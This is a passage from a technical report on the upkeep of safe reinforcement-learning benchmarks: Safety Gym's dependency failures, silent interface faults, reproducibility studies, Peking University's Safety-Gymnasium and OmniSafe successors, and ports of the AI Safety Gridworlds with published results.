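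The second error is `module 'numpy' has no attribute 'complex'`. Version 1.17.4 still had that name, but NumPy's developers removed it in December 2022, so the error appears only when a newer NumPy has replaced the old one. A user therefore risks the first error by keeping the pinned version and the second by dropping it. The repair is tiny, judging by the fix for a similar name, `np.int`. NumPy's developers recommend writing plain `int` instead, in an error message quoted in a 2023 GitHub report about an unrelated program.

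mujoco-py has the opposite problem, a requirement that is too loose. OpenAI wrote much of it in Cython, a language that mixes Python with C and has a translator of the same name to turn it into C code. The project accepts Cython 0.27.2 or anything later, according to Ecosyste.ms, so the installer picks the newest version. Since July 2023 that has been Cython 3.0 or one of its successors, which handle errors differently. A function now passes errors on to the code that called it unless the programmer marks it `noexcept`. mujoco-py gives MuJoCo a function for handling warnings, but MuJoCo's side accepts only functions that never pass on errors, and the translation stops.

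The user sees a message beginning "Cannot assign type", as in the Stack Overflow question *import mujoco py is giving me compiling errors*. The message includes a suggestion to add `noexcept`, and Cython's migration guide describes a setting that restores the old behaviour. Either fix is easy for someone who knows Cython, but most people installing Safety Gym want to train a robot and have never written any Cython.

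Next, a C compiler has to turn the translated code into something the computer can run. mujoco-py works with only some versions of GCC, the usual compiler on Linux. In one GitHub discussion, mostly among users of macOS Catalina, one user recommended GCC 6 and another replied that it did not work. A third removed versions 7 and 9 and installed version 8. One person had the same problem on Ubuntu 16.04, which OpenAI had tested. Nobody in the thread seems to have found the cause.

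These errors can also appear when the first experiment starts, after the installation seemed to succeed. *Working with MuJoCo-based environments*, a guide from the machine-learning library PyTorch written partly for people who still need the old connector, explains that mujoco-py does some of its compiling the first time a program imports it.

### MuJoCo and the graphics libraries

Users of mujoco-py have to install MuJoCo separately. They download an archive, unpack it in a hidden folder named `.mujoco` and set several environment variables so that other programs can find it. If the folder is missing, they get the message "You appear to be missing MuJoCo", as in an April 2020 report on GitHub. MuJoCo versions before 2.1.0 still require an activation key, which anyone can now download for free.

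Old versions of the simulator also don't support every new computer. MuJoCo 2.0 predates Apple's 2020 switch to its own processors and has no native version for them. In April 2024, a Safety Gym user opened an issue saying that a description file would not load on Windows and asking whether the suite worked there at all. OpenAI had therefore not archived Safety Gym by then, since an archived project accepts no new issues.

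Servers without a screen, where researchers do most of their training, cause the most trouble. PyTorch warns that setting up mujoco-py "will most likely cause some problems" and lists 16, mostly with graphics. MuJoCo can draw through three libraries. GLFW needs a screen. OSMesa works without one but can't use the graphics processor. EGL works without a screen and can use the graphics processor, but it needs driver files that a minimal container may lack.

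Typical error messages are `GL/glew.h: No such file or directory` and `Failed to initialize OpenGL`. The first can stop even users who don't need to render images, because importing mujoco-py compiles its rendering code. The second can occur on a shared cluster when the scheduler numbers only the graphics cards assigned to a job, while EGL numbers every card in the machine, so the program may try to use the wrong one.

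A working installation may still be slow. Ji and colleagues report that mujoco-py loses much of its rendering speed on servers without a display, and that Safety-Gymnasium renders twice as fast on a CPU.

### Gym and TensorFlow 1

Gym's own maintainers had trouble with this chain. Around the end of 2020, they stopped installing MuJoCo in Gym's automatic tests on Python 3.8 and 3.9, according to a discussion on GitHub. One of them recalled that the team had tried MuJoCo 2.0 and decided that fixing everything it broke was not worth the effort. OpenAI was struggling to keep its main RL package compatible with its own connector, so Safety Gym, a much smaller project, had little chance of getting such repairs.

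Moving to a slightly newer Gym may not help. Modern installers reject Gym 0.21.0, a widely used version from 2021, even though the package has not changed. Installers have become stricter about how a package describes its requirements, and one of Gym 0.21.0's requirements has a misplaced full stop.

Anyone who wants to repeat OpenAI's experiments also needs safety-starter-agents, a set of algorithms that depends on version 1 of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Google released version 2, which is very different, in September 2019, two months before OpenAI published the algorithms, so they were out of date from the start. In *OmniSafe*, a paper that introduces a replacement library, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) complain that OpenAI never updated them.

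Google published no TensorFlow 1 packages for Python 3.8 or later. On those versions, installation fails with a "no matching distribution" error, and someone who installs TensorFlow 2 instead gets errors about missing functions such as `placeholder`. Running the environments together with the original algorithms requires Python 3.6 or 3.7, both of which Python's developers had stopped supporting by mid-2023.

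Other projects have inherited these requirements. One repository of safe RL algorithms, indexed by Ecosyste.ms, lists TensorFlow 1.15.4 and two exact versions of mujoco-py, which can't be installed together. The newer Safety-Gymnasium suite doesn't use mujoco-py, but according to Ecosyste.ms, its developers had to exclude Python 3.11 for a time because pygame, a library for making games, did not work with it.

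### Failures that produce no error

In the failures described so far, the program stops and prints a message. A failure can also be silent, meaning that the program runs but gives different results. The black images on PyTorch's list are an example, since an agent that learns from a camera could keep training on them.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of using RL to train language models, describes one failure of each kind. In the loud one, which resembles mujoco-py's, AutoAWQ, a tool for compressing models, stopped working with newer versions of another library after its developers archived it. The team decided it was not worth repairing.

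The silent failure involved a small add-on that speeds up a language model by predicting its next words, which the model then accepts or rejects. After an update to the software that runs the model, the acceptance rate fell from about 0.283 to 0.0005, with no error message. The team had lost some of the original launch settings, so the update may not have been the only cause.

For Safety Gym, the most likely source of silent errors is a change to Gym's interface. Safety Gym's `step` command returns the original four values, including a single flag, `done`, that marks the end of an episode, and a set of additional information that contains the cost. Gym has used five values since version 0.26, released in September 2022, because it replaced `done` with two flags. The `terminated` flag marks a true ending, and `truncated` marks a time limit or another interruption from outside the task, a distinction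 that Towers and colleagues illustrate with their car race.

Mixing old and new code first raises an error such as `too many values to unpack (expected 4)`. Someone porting an environment can remove the error by returning the old `done` as `terminated` and always setting `truncated` to false. The code will then run, but it will report every time-limit cutoff as a true ending.

This matters because of how agents learn. Many RL algorithms estimate the value of each state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate towards a target:

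- If the episode continues, or a time limit cut it off: target = r + γV(s′)
- If the episode truly ended: target = r

Here r is the reward for the step, γ the discount (how much a reward counts if it comes one step later) and V(s′) the estimated value of the next state. Suppose the reward is 1, the discount 0.99 and the next state's value 50. If the time limit interrupted the robot, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. If the port reports a true ending instead, the target is 1, and the agent learns a far lower value for the same position.

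The error can spread back to earlier steps. If the algorithm adds up discounted rewards to the end of the episode, the target 100 steps before the limit will be too low by 49.5 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 18.

The mistake would affect nearly every episode in Safety Gym, since the robot normally goes from one goal to the next until its 1,000 steps run out. It could also make the agent underestimate danger. Many constrained algorithms also estimate future cost, and a false ending sets that estimate to zero too. If the current step costs nothing and the next state's expected cost is 10, the target should be 9.9, but the agent would learn a target of 0, as if the position were safe.

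Researchers may not notice faults in the data passing between an environment and a learning algorithm. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) deliberately introduced up to 23 kinds of these faults, such as time limits reported as true endings, using four simulated environments. They then checked whether the agent's reward still rose by a normal amount during training. This check caught fewer than half of the faulty runs when the fault affected every value it could reach, and at most one in ten otherwise.

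In the same experiments, 723 of the 728 faulty runs with normal-looking learning curves produced agents that scored within the normal range or better when Gou and Lu tested them in a clean environment. This is some reassurance, but all four tasks gave frequent rewards, and the researchers warn that the result may not hold for harder ones. They also didn't measure safety costs, and a check on reward alone would miss an agent that earned its usual reward while hitting more vases.

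The researchers kept a full record of each step on both sides and compared the two. This comparison caught every fault in the data wherever they used it, and on the simplest task it added about 3 percent to training time. They also found silent faults in popular software. CleanRL, a collection of RL algorithms, specifies Gymnasium 0.29, and with Gymnasium 1.3 it trained normally but recorded no episodes.

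There is less evidence that the physics changes silently. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, compared 350 pairs of releases across 11 RL environments by checking whether physical constraints, such as the fixed length of a robot's arm, still held. They found no sign that the motion had changed, though passing the test doesn't prove that two versions are identical. In InvertedDoublePendulum, tiny numerical differences grow so quickly that long comparisons are of little use. They also found an old error in Reacher, a robot-arm task, where part of the observation is out of date. The study did not cover Safety Gym, but its results suggest checking the interface and the observations first when porting the suite.

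### How often old research code still runs

Nobody appears to have tried installing a sample of old RL environments. The nearest evidence comes from other research code, much of it in notebooks (documents that combine code with its output).

Samuel and Mietchen (2022), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, tried to re-run 4,169 Python notebooks that came with a list of dependencies. The listed packages failed to install for 1,485 of them. Of the remaining 2,684 notebooks, 396 ran without errors and 245 gave the original results. In a larger round in 2023, installation again failed for about a third of 15,817 notebooks. The researchers found nothing wrong with the lists and suspected that the failures came from indirect dependencies, the packages that the listed packages need.

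*Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?* (2025) covers a broader set of 42,546 notebooks. Missing modules stopped 23,476 of them, by far the most common problem reported. *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* tested files in R, a statistical language, from more than 2,000 studies, mostly in the social sciences. *OpenSAFELY*, an article about a platform for analysing health records, summarises that study's results.

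*Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) is the closest in subject to the safety environments, but it had only 39 cases. The study first ran the code as found, then made limited repairs.

| Code | Sample | Ran at first | Ran after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical notebooks with dependency lists | 4,169 notebooks | 9.5% | Not reported |
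| Public notebooks | 42,546 notebooks | 18.5% | Not reported |
| R code | Files from more than 2,000 studies | 26% | 44% |
| Machine-learning research software | 39 cases | 33% | 62% |

These percentages don't give the odds that a particular RL environment will run. Many notebooks are rough work never meant for anyone else to use, and a common reason they fail is a missing list of dependencies, which Safety Gym's package includes. But most notebooks don't need a separate simulator, a particular C compiler or a graphics driver. The studies also test code of many ages at one moment, so they can't show how fast it decays.

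The causes of failure in the machine-learning study apply to safety environments better than its percentages do. The study lists obsolete packages, removed functions, compiled components and special hardware among the obstacles, and Safety Gym has had trouble with all of them. *PufferLib* (2024), which introduces a tool for connecting RL software, reports that many widely used environments have unresolved conflicts with Gym or Gymnasium. The AI Safety Gridworlds should be easier to keep running because they have few dependencies.

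Old code that runs again may still not reproduce its original results. *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (2026) describes a system that automatically builds a container for each notebook. In these containers, 71.5 percent of the notebooks with no list of dependencies ran to the end, but the results often differed from the originals.

AI agents could make these repairs easier. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, and 73 of its 400 runs recovered the target result. One agent, MiniMax-M2.7, failed five times because some packages had no prebuilt version for the test machines' processors, but another, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, worked around the same problem. The most common execution mistake, found in 63 runs, was rebuilding an experiment and never checking its result. An agent that does this might well get Safety Gym to install, but its user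 would still have to check whether the tasks behaved as they did in 2019.

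## Case study: the Peking University successors to Safety Gym

A group at Peking University rebuilt Safety Gym instead of repairing it. The group created the repository for the successor, Safety-Gymnasium, in January 2023 and published a paper on it that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It also wrote two libraries of learning algorithms, SafePO and the larger OmniSafe, to replace OpenAI's safety-starter-agents. SafePO came out with the environments. Researchers still download the rebuilt suite, but the group has not released a new version since August 2023, and the code is starting to develop the same kinds of problems as the original.

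### Why the group took over

In the Safety-Gymnasium paper, Ji and colleagues complained that mujoco-py had received no updates or support since 2021. They also found Safety Gym cumbersome to install, thought its three robots and three tasks were too few, and wanted more realistic scenes for agents that learn from camera images. They hoped that a suite without these problems would let researchers concentrate on algorithms. In a footnote, they wrote that they had "no intention of attacking Safety Gym", which had inspired their work.

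The group also needed a working benchmark for its own research. Ji and a co-author, Juntao Dai, had helped invent CUP, a 2022 safe RL algorithm that is now part of SafePO. A team that ranks its own algorithm has a conflict of interest, but the published results don't favor CUP. On the task where the Car robot had to press buttons, CUP's average cost was 5.5 times the limit, the highest of the eight constrained algorithms compared.

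### What the group kept, rewrote and added

Safety-Gymnasium keeps all of Safety Gym's robots and jobs, most of its dangers and its three levels of difficulty.

| Part | From Safety Gym | New |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | Point, Car, Doggo | Racecar, Ant |
| Tasks | Goal, Button, Push | Circle, Run, Velocity |
| Sources of cost | Hazard zones, vases, pillars, gremlins | Boundary walls, speed limits |
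| Scenes for camera input | Basic shapes | Construction sites, race tracks |
| Simulator | MuJoCo through mujoco-py | MuJoCo through DeepMind's package, and Isaac Gym for some tasks |

The most important change was replacing mujoco-py, the layer between the tasks and the simulator, with DeepMind's official package. Users no longer need the particular versions of GCC that mujoco-py works with. The group also made tasks easier to define. A developer chooses the objects in the scene and writes a reward function, and the suite calculates the cost from the objects. According to the README by Ji and colleagues, a new environment takes no more than 100 lines of code on average.

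Some of the parts inherited from Safety Gym behave differently. The group adjusted the physical parameters of the Point and Car robots because both oscillated too much. It also reported that one of Safety Gym's simulated distance sensors could not detect low-lying objects. Changes like these are probably improvements, but because of them an agent may score differently in the two suites.

The paper also criticises Safety Gym's cost signal, which is always 0 or 1 by default. A robot that nudges a vase gets the same cost as one that sends it flying, and breaking two rules at once gets the same cost as breaking one. However, the group still uses this kind of signal in its own Velocity tasks, where the cost is 1 whenever the robot exceeds the speed limit and 0 otherwise.

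Safety-Gymnasium's `step` command returns Gymnasium's usual five values plus a sixth, the cost. Programs written for plain Gymnasium therefore need a small adjustment, and the suite includes converters in both directions. The suite also has separate flags for true endings and time limits, which avoids the false endings that a careless port of Safety Gym could introduce.

The additions cover several areas of research that Safety Gym barely touched or left out:

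- **Speed limits.** Standard MuJoCo robots such as Ant and Humanoid earn more reward by moving faster, but have to stay below a set speed. Other researchers already used tasks like this, but according to the README they had no official library.
- **Vision.** The agent sees colour images, with or without depth information, of places such as a building site with fuel drums or a racing circuit.
- **Several agents.** Each agent controls part of one body. In one version of Ant, for example, four agents control a leg each. They share a reward, but each has its own costs and limits.
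- **Graphics processors.** Two robotic hands pass an object between them in Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs many copies of a scene in parallel on a graphics processor. In one task, a joint of the forefinger can turn 20 degrees either way, but the agent incurs a cost when it turns more than 10.

### SafePO, OmniSafe and the separation of algorithms from environments

SafePO contains 16 algorithms, each in its own file. Ji and colleagues checked them line by line against accepted open-source versions, where those existed, and compared their scores with those of older libraries. They concluded that SafePO did as well as the older libraries or better.

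Their results for PPO with an adjustable penalty, one of OpenAI's original baselines, are more mixed. Across all ten test tasks, SafePO's version had the better ratio of reward to cost, 0.64 against 0.41 for OpenAI's code, but the advantage came from the six new Velocity tasks. On the four tasks inherited from Safety Gym, OpenAI's code earned more reward on average (0.34 of an unconstrained agent's, against 0.28) and stayed within the cost limit on all four, while SafePO's version exceeded it on two. The comparison used only a handful of training runs, so the difference may be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that the newer version of an algorithm is better.

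OmniSafe is more ambitious, with over 30 algorithms. It includes methods that learn from recorded data and methods that build a model of the world and plan with it. Safe RL algorithms are hard to combine because they make different assumptions about the problem, and environments also differ in what they accept and return. The OmniSafe paper by Ji and colleagues describes how the library puts layers of code between the two sides:

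1. Several copies of the environment run at once and produce observations, rewards and costs.
2. An environment wrapper tracks their state and restarts any episode that has ended.
3. An adapter puts the data into the form that the chosen type of algorithm expects.
4. The learner uses the data to improve the agent.
5. An action wrapper translates the agent's output into commands that the environment understands.

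The adapter can also change the problem the agent has to solve. In the Sauté RL method, for instance, the agent sees what fraction of its cost allowance remains. If the limit is 25 and the agent has incurred a cost of 10, it sees that 60 percent is left. Once the allowance runs out, the agent receives a penalty instead of the usual reward. To use this method, a researcher replaces the standard adapter with the Sauté RL adapter and leaves the environment unchanged.

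This design should also make upkeep easier. If Gymnasium's developers change its interface again, OmniSafe's maintainers can make most of the repairs in the wrappers instead of editing 30 algorithms. Somebody still has to make those repairs, though, and a May 2024 copy of the README from PKU-Alignment, the group's GitHub account, lists testing only on Python 3.8 to 3.10.

### Who did the work and who paid

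The Safety-Gymnasium paper has ten authors, but a few people wrote most of the code. The index entry for the repository of Ji and colleagues covers the first 65 commits, from roughly the first year:

| Account | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| muchvo | 38 | 58% |
| Xuehai Pan | 9 | 14% |
| zmsn-2077 | 9 | 14% |
| Jiayi Zhou | 4 | 6% |
| Others, including two automated accounts | 5 | 8% |

Commit counts are a rough measure, since one commit can fix a typo or add a family of tasks. But the release history also suggests a small team. muchvo and zmsn-2077 published all 12 releases, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of safety-gymnasium*.

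People with no formal connection to the group's projects asked questions but contributed very little code. They opened almost half of the issues, while members and collaborators submitted 94 of the 97 pull requests, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / OmniSafeAI issue stats*, which covers the projects under an earlier account name.

Chinese public funds paid for at least part of the work. Ji and colleagues acknowledge one grant from the National Key R&D Program of China and another from the Beijing Municipal Science & Technology Commission. The paper doesn't give the amounts or show how they were split between research and software. The acknowledgements don't list OpenAI, which published the original suite, or any of the foreign laboratories that use the new one.

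### The successors' own upkeep

The group published all 12 releases within seven months of creating the repository. Many of the later releases added features for the paper, which was under review that summer. The notes for version 1.1.0 mention a "comprehensive exposition" of the tasks' real-world relevance, which sounds like a reply to a reviewer.

The code has changed very little since then. In February 2025, RepositoryStats' *PKU-Alignment / safety-gymnasium* listed 70 commits, only five more than in the first year, with the latest made nine months earlier, in about May 2024.

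Other sources give later dates. One index records a push to Ji and colleagues' repository on 27 February 2025. An unofficial copy of a GitHub topic page, *safe policy optimization*, lists it as "Updated Dec 4, 2025". This is probably the date of another push, not of a new star. The same page lists SafeDreamer, another of the group's projects, as last updated in April 2024, and SafeDreamer has probably gained stars since. These dates can all be right because, as with Safety Gym, the pushes may not have changed the main code. By mid-2026 there was still no release newer than 1.2.0.

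Meanwhile, the software underneath has moved on. Safety-Gymnasium pins all six of its main dependencies to exact versions.

| Software | Safety-Gymnasium's requirement | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 2.3.0 | 4.0.1, released in November 2026 |
| Gymnasium | 0.26.3 or 0.28.1 | 1.3.0 |
| Python | 3.8 to 3.10 | MuJoCo 4.0.1 needs 3.11 or later |

The index lists Gymnasium 0.26.3, while the release notes mention a move to 0.28.1. Both versions are far behind Gymnasium 1.3.0, which its developers test on Python 3.10 to 3.13.

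Exact pins give everyone who installs the suite the same physics, so an update to MuJoCo can't change their benchmark scores. But they also make the suite harder to combine with current software. DeepMind no longer supports Python 3.10 in its newest MuJoCo package, and Safety-Gymnasium's README rules out Python 3.11, so no version of Python meets both sets of requirements. Python's developers also planned to end security fixes for 3.10 in October 2026. After that, none of the Python versions that Safety-Gymnasium's developers say it runs on would still be supported.

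Users who install Ji and colleagues' suite from PyPI also get an old version. According to the README, versions 1.1.0 and 1.2.0 were too large for PyPI, so users must download them by hand. The new scenes are probably the reason, since the repository takes up 490 megabytes, thousands of times more than the AI Safety Gridworlds. The developers promised to store the large files separately, but PyPI still offered version 1.0.0 in May 2026.

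A security company's list of versions for the package by Ji and colleagues contradicts this, because it includes both 1.2.0 and 1.2.1, the second dated 24 August 2023. The developers may have uploaded these versions and then withdrawn them. PyPI lets owners "yank" a version, which keeps it on record but tells installers to skip it. Download figures fit this explanation. In one quarter of 2026, version 1.0.0 made up 43 percent of the package's downloads, the most of any version. If 1.2.1 were available normally, it would probably be ahead, since installers choose the newest version by default.

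More than half of the downloads were of other versions, mostly older than 1.0.0. Some of these downloads may have come from automated tests, but papers that use Safety-Gymnasium could still be as hard to compare as papers that use the gridworlds.

Users also get fewer answers now. In the year to mid-2024 they opened 12 issues, with an average of 2.8 comments each, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / PKU-Alignment / safety-gymnasium issue stats*. In the year to about September 2025 they opened nine, with an average of 0.8 comments, and apparently nobody closed any of them. New pull requests fell from 23 to five, and the group accepted two of those five. Users can't count on getting problems fixed, although the project isn't abandoned as mujoco-py is.

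OmniSafe has had more attention, with 189 commits by February 2025. The latest was then four months old, according to RepositoryStats' *PKU-Alignment / omnisafe*.

### The move to language models

Much of the group's work is now on large language models. On its GitHub page, PKU-Alignment says it focuses on making these models safer and less toxic. The page still features Safety-Gymnasium, SafePO and OmniSafe, but the featured project with the most stars is Safe RLHF, which has about 1,600 compared with 571 for Safety-Gymnasium.

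Safe RLHF applies constrained RL to text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Safe RLHF uses one model to score how helpful an answer is (the reward) and another to score how harmful it is (the cost), then trains the language model to be more helpful while keeping harm below a limit. Ray and colleagues set the same problem for robots, and the Safety-Gymnasium paper cites Safe RLHF as evidence that safe RL is useful.

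Five of Safety-Gymnasium's ten authors (Ji, Dai, Pan, Ruiyang Sun and Yaodong Yang) also worked on Safe RLHF. Both papers date from 2023, so the five worked on language models and robot environments at about the same time. Safety-Gymnasium's releases stopped that year. Maintaining it would have competed for their time with Safe RLHF, which was newer and more popular, though it would be too simple to say they dropped one project for the other.

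Upkeep of Safe RLHF may be ending too. At the end of March 2026, Ecosyste.ms still listed its last push as 24 November 2025. PKU-Alignment has since returned to robots, but with different software. In early 2026, its listed repositories included VLA-Arena and SafeVLA, which concern models that control robots using images and written instructions.

### GUARD and safe-control-gym

Other academic groups also built suites for safe RL. Safe-control-gym, the University of Toronto suite that runs on PyBullet, is more of an alternative to Safety Gym than a successor. It is for researchers who want to combine RL with control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems. According to Ji and colleagues, users can set constraints and then disturb the robot's inputs, its state or physical properties such as its mass. This tests whether an agent stays safe when conditions differ from those in training,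 which Safety Gym's tasks don't test directly.

GUARD, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published in 2023, is much closer to Safety-Gymnasium. Both offer a choice of robots, tasks and constraints, along with their own versions of the main algorithms. Two universities therefore worked on similar projects at about the same time. The field would probably have gained more from a second maintainer for one suite than from a second suite, although competition can expose mistakes.

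### Whether academic groups make good inheritors

The Peking University group had strong reasons to take over Safety Gym. It used the benchmark, so it noticed faults that an outside contractor might have missed, such as the sensor that failed to detect low objects. It also knew the algorithms well enough to test the new tasks properly. Its members could publish a conference paper on a new suite, which gave them a professional reward for months of programming.

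However, that reward is mostly for new work. An early description of the package on PyPI lists four plans: vision-based environments, more robots, tests on different versions of Python, and tests on Windows and macOS. The group delivered the first two, which feature prominently in the paper. It fixed at least one Windows fault but never added support for newer versions of Python. That would have meant loosening a version pin, which was not publishable work.

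Academic jobs are also often temporary. Jiayi Zhou, one of three joint lead authors, was a visitor at Peking University when he worked on Safety-Gymnasium, and at least two of OmniSafe's authors gave student email addresses. When one account makes more than half of a project's commits, work can nearly stop if that person graduates or loses interest. Nothing in the public record shows that this happened here, and OpenAI also stopped maintaining Safety Gym despite having much greater resources.

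The group delayed abandonment but did not prevent it. The delay was still valuable because it gave researchers several years of a benchmark that they could install with one command, and the package by Ji and colleagues was still being downloaded about 2,700 times a month in 2026. The next maintainer will also have an easier job. Reviving Safety Gym meant rewriting its connection to the simulator, whereas Safety-Gymnasium already uses a package that DeepMind maintains. The licence allows anyone to update Safety-Gymnasium, which would mean moving to newer versions of six dependencies, finding somewhere to store the large files and checking that the scores had not changed.

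So far, the more visible response has been to start again with new code. The mjx-safety-gym package on PyPI has a setup script for a computing cluster at ETH Zurich, which suggests that another university group wrote it for its own research. Its published file list shows one robot, Point, and one example environment, in which the robot must reach a goal.

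## Case study: ports and extensions of the AI Safety Gridworlds

Individuals and small groups adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds for purposes such as connecting them to Gym, adding new kinds of reward or testing language models. No successor matched the scale of Safety-Gymnasium.

### The main versions

DeepMind's environments have their own "reset" and "step" commands, which return data in a different form from Gym's, so the first ports adapted the environments for agents written for Gym. A GitHub user called n0p2 wrote an early Gym wrapper and a separate viewer. David Lindner's *safe_grid_gym* combined the two and added automated image output and tests that use DeepMind's recorded demonstrations. It also has a new version of the boat race in which the agent sees the last two boards, so it can tell which way it has just moved.

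DeepMind's repository had no setup file, which Python's installer needs to treat code as a package. Lindner's project therefore relies on a fork that adds one.

The largest extension is a fork of Leike and colleagues' code under the GitHub account levitation-opensource, created on 13 May 2022 according to GitHub. Its main developer is Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher. The fork includes code from n0p2 and Lindner and works with Gym, Gymnasium and PettingZoo, a similar interface for environments with several agents. Pihlakas also added random maps, detailed logs and support for several separate rewards.

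*Safety Gridworlds Gymnasium*, a package on PyPI, is a more direct translation of the original grids. Its developer calls the other ports outdated and hard to modify. This is fair to say of Lindner's, which uses Gym's old four-value `step` command, but less so of Pihlakas's fork, which supports Gymnasium. The package lacks the friend-or-foe grid, includes only one of the three conveyor-belt variants, and has no tests to confirm that its grids score agents as DeepMind's do.

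| Version | Main change | Interface | Does it still run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| n0p2's tools | Gym wrapper and viewer | Old Gym | Unclear; Lindner's port replaced them |
| safe_grid_gym | Tests, packaging, image output | Old Gym | Probably, with an old version of Gym |
| levitation-opensource fork | Several agents and rewards | Gym, Gymnasium, PettingZoo | Probably; Pihlakas published new results from it in November 2025 |
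| Safety Gridworlds Gymnasium | Direct translation | Gymnasium | Probably, but incomplete |

### Keeping the hidden score from the agent

A port of the gridworlds has to give the hidden performance score to the experimenter without showing it to the agent. Gym has no special place for such a score. A typical wrapper handles each step like this:

1. The agent chooses an action, such as "left", and the wrapper passes it to DeepMind's environment.
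2. The pycolab game moves the agent and works out the visible reward. It also adds any hidden points to a running total, which it stores in an internal object called the "plot".
3. DeepMind's environment returns a "timestep", which contains the board, the visible reward and a label that shows whether the episode has ended.
4. The wrapper returns the board as Gym's observation and the visible reward as Gym's reward.
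5. The wrapper reads the hidden total, subtracts the total from the previous step and puts the difference in `info`, Gym's slot for additional information.
6. The experimenter's code records the difference, while the learning algorithm uses only the observation, the reward and the end-of-episode flag.

In the absent-supervisor grid, an agent that crosses the forbidden tile unobserved receives the usual reward of −1 for that step. The experimenter's log shows −31 because the hidden score includes a 30-point penalty.

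The safety score can leak to the agent at several points, including through the observation. According to the README for the levitation-opensource fork of Leike and colleagues' suite, observations include various metrics and running reward totals. This is deliberate, since an agent may need information such as how hungry it is. But if a researcher adds a safety score to those metrics, a wrapper that passes on the whole observation will reveal it.

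The fork can also add all its separate rewards into one number, though this option is off by default. If the option is on and one of those rewards is a safety measure intended only for evaluation, the agent will learn to maximise that measure.

A hidden score reported in `info` can still be used in training. Safety Gym reports its cost there, and constrained algorithms read that cost during training. If someone runs such an algorithm on the gridworlds and uses the hidden score as the cost, the agent will be training on the test. Researchers can also leak the score even if the code is correct, by trying many settings and keeping the one with the best hidden score.

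A simple check for leaks in the code is to replace the hidden score with random numbers and repeat a training run with the same random seed. If the agent then behaves differently, it has access to the score.

### A grid with hunger, thirst and gold

Most of the fork's new environments extend DeepMind's island grid. *Descriptions of the new gridworlds experiments* explains the variants, including `food_drink_bounded_gold`, which has single sources of food, drink and gold that never run out.

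The agent gets hungrier and thirstier over time, and it receives a separate penalty for each, in proportion to what it lacks. Eating and drinking earn no reward, but they reduce these penalties until the agent is full and can't take any more. Gold earns a reward every time, without limit. An agent that stays beside the gold keeps earning reward while its penalties rise, so it does better by leaving now and then to eat and drink.

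Optional settings make the task harder by letting the agent die of hunger or thirst, penalizing it for overeating, or letting it permanently exhaust the food and drink by consuming them too fast.

Unlike DeepMind's specification problems, this grid gives the agent all the information it needs, because the agent sees the penalties for hunger and thirst. The difficulty is in balancing several goals. Pihlakas's argument for such tasks comes from biology. Living things need to keep food, water and temperature within a healthy range, a process called homeostasis, while a standard RL agent tries to get as much reward as possible.

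Other parts of the fork are less complete. An extended version of the boat race has six rewards, including a penalty for running people over, but the descriptions list its experiments as "yet to be implemented".

### Results from the extended grids

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) used the fork to build eight main benchmarks and one warm-up task. The agent moves around a five-by-five area for 400 steps per test episode. In Food Sharing, two agents need the same food tile, but only one can eat at a time. An agent earns a cooperation point when it lets the other eat.

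Pihlakas tested three standard RL algorithms: PPO, A2C and DQN (which Rainbow extends). Pihlakas paired each with three network designs and trained every combination from scratch 100 times per benchmark, for about a million steps each time. An agent that moved at random and another that followed hand-written rules gave rough lower and upper bounds on performance.

The language model GPT-4o-mini received a text description of nearby objects and replied with a one-word action. It had one practice episode with its rewards shown, then one test episode with them hidden. Pihlakas ran it only once per benchmark because of the cost.

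The table shows average scores on maps that changed between episodes. The DQN column is for the simplest of the three networks.

| Benchmark | Random | DQN | GPT-4o-mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger Tiles | −1.15 | 19.47 | 19.85 | 19.89 |
| Predators | −3.81 | 19.00 | −67.25 | 18.19 |
| Food Homeostasis | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food Sustainability | 9.04 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
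| Food-Drink Homeostasis, Gold | −177.25 | −174.82 | −169.05 | 16.73 |
| Food Sharing | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

DQN learned to avoid danger but did little better than chance when it had to keep its food level in range. PPO and A2C were generally worse. The hand-written rules scored well on the homeostasis tasks, so the tasks are possible. These averages don't show why the trained agents failed. An agent that eats far too much and one that never learned to eat can both get a very low score, but only the first fits Pihlakas's concern about agents that maximise without limit. The environment records the penalties for eating too much and too little separately, so publishing them would help show which failure occurred.

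Oddly, random movement did best in Food Sustainability. Food grows back more slowly when little is left, and the random agent took so long to find any that the food had time to spread across the map.

Scores also depended heavily on whether the map layout varied. On Danger Tiles, PPO with the simplest network averaged −0.98 when the layout varied and 16.87 when it stayed the same. Pihlakas notes that DeepMind's original maps had fixed layouts. A good score on such a map may therefore mean that the agent memorised a route rather than learned to avoid danger.

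### Language models without a grid

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the maps and kept only the balancing problems. At each step, a language model received a few numbers and replied with how much of each resource to consume. The paper tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini in ten runs of 100 steps per task.

Both models could usually keep one quantity near its target. When they had to manage two independent quantities, they often started well but then pushed one of them far too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini raised its consumption by five units at a time, with a few interruptions, until it was consuming 325 units in a single step. By then the quantity was 10,984 above its target of 100. The model earned 325 points for consumption in that step and lost 109,840 for the excess.

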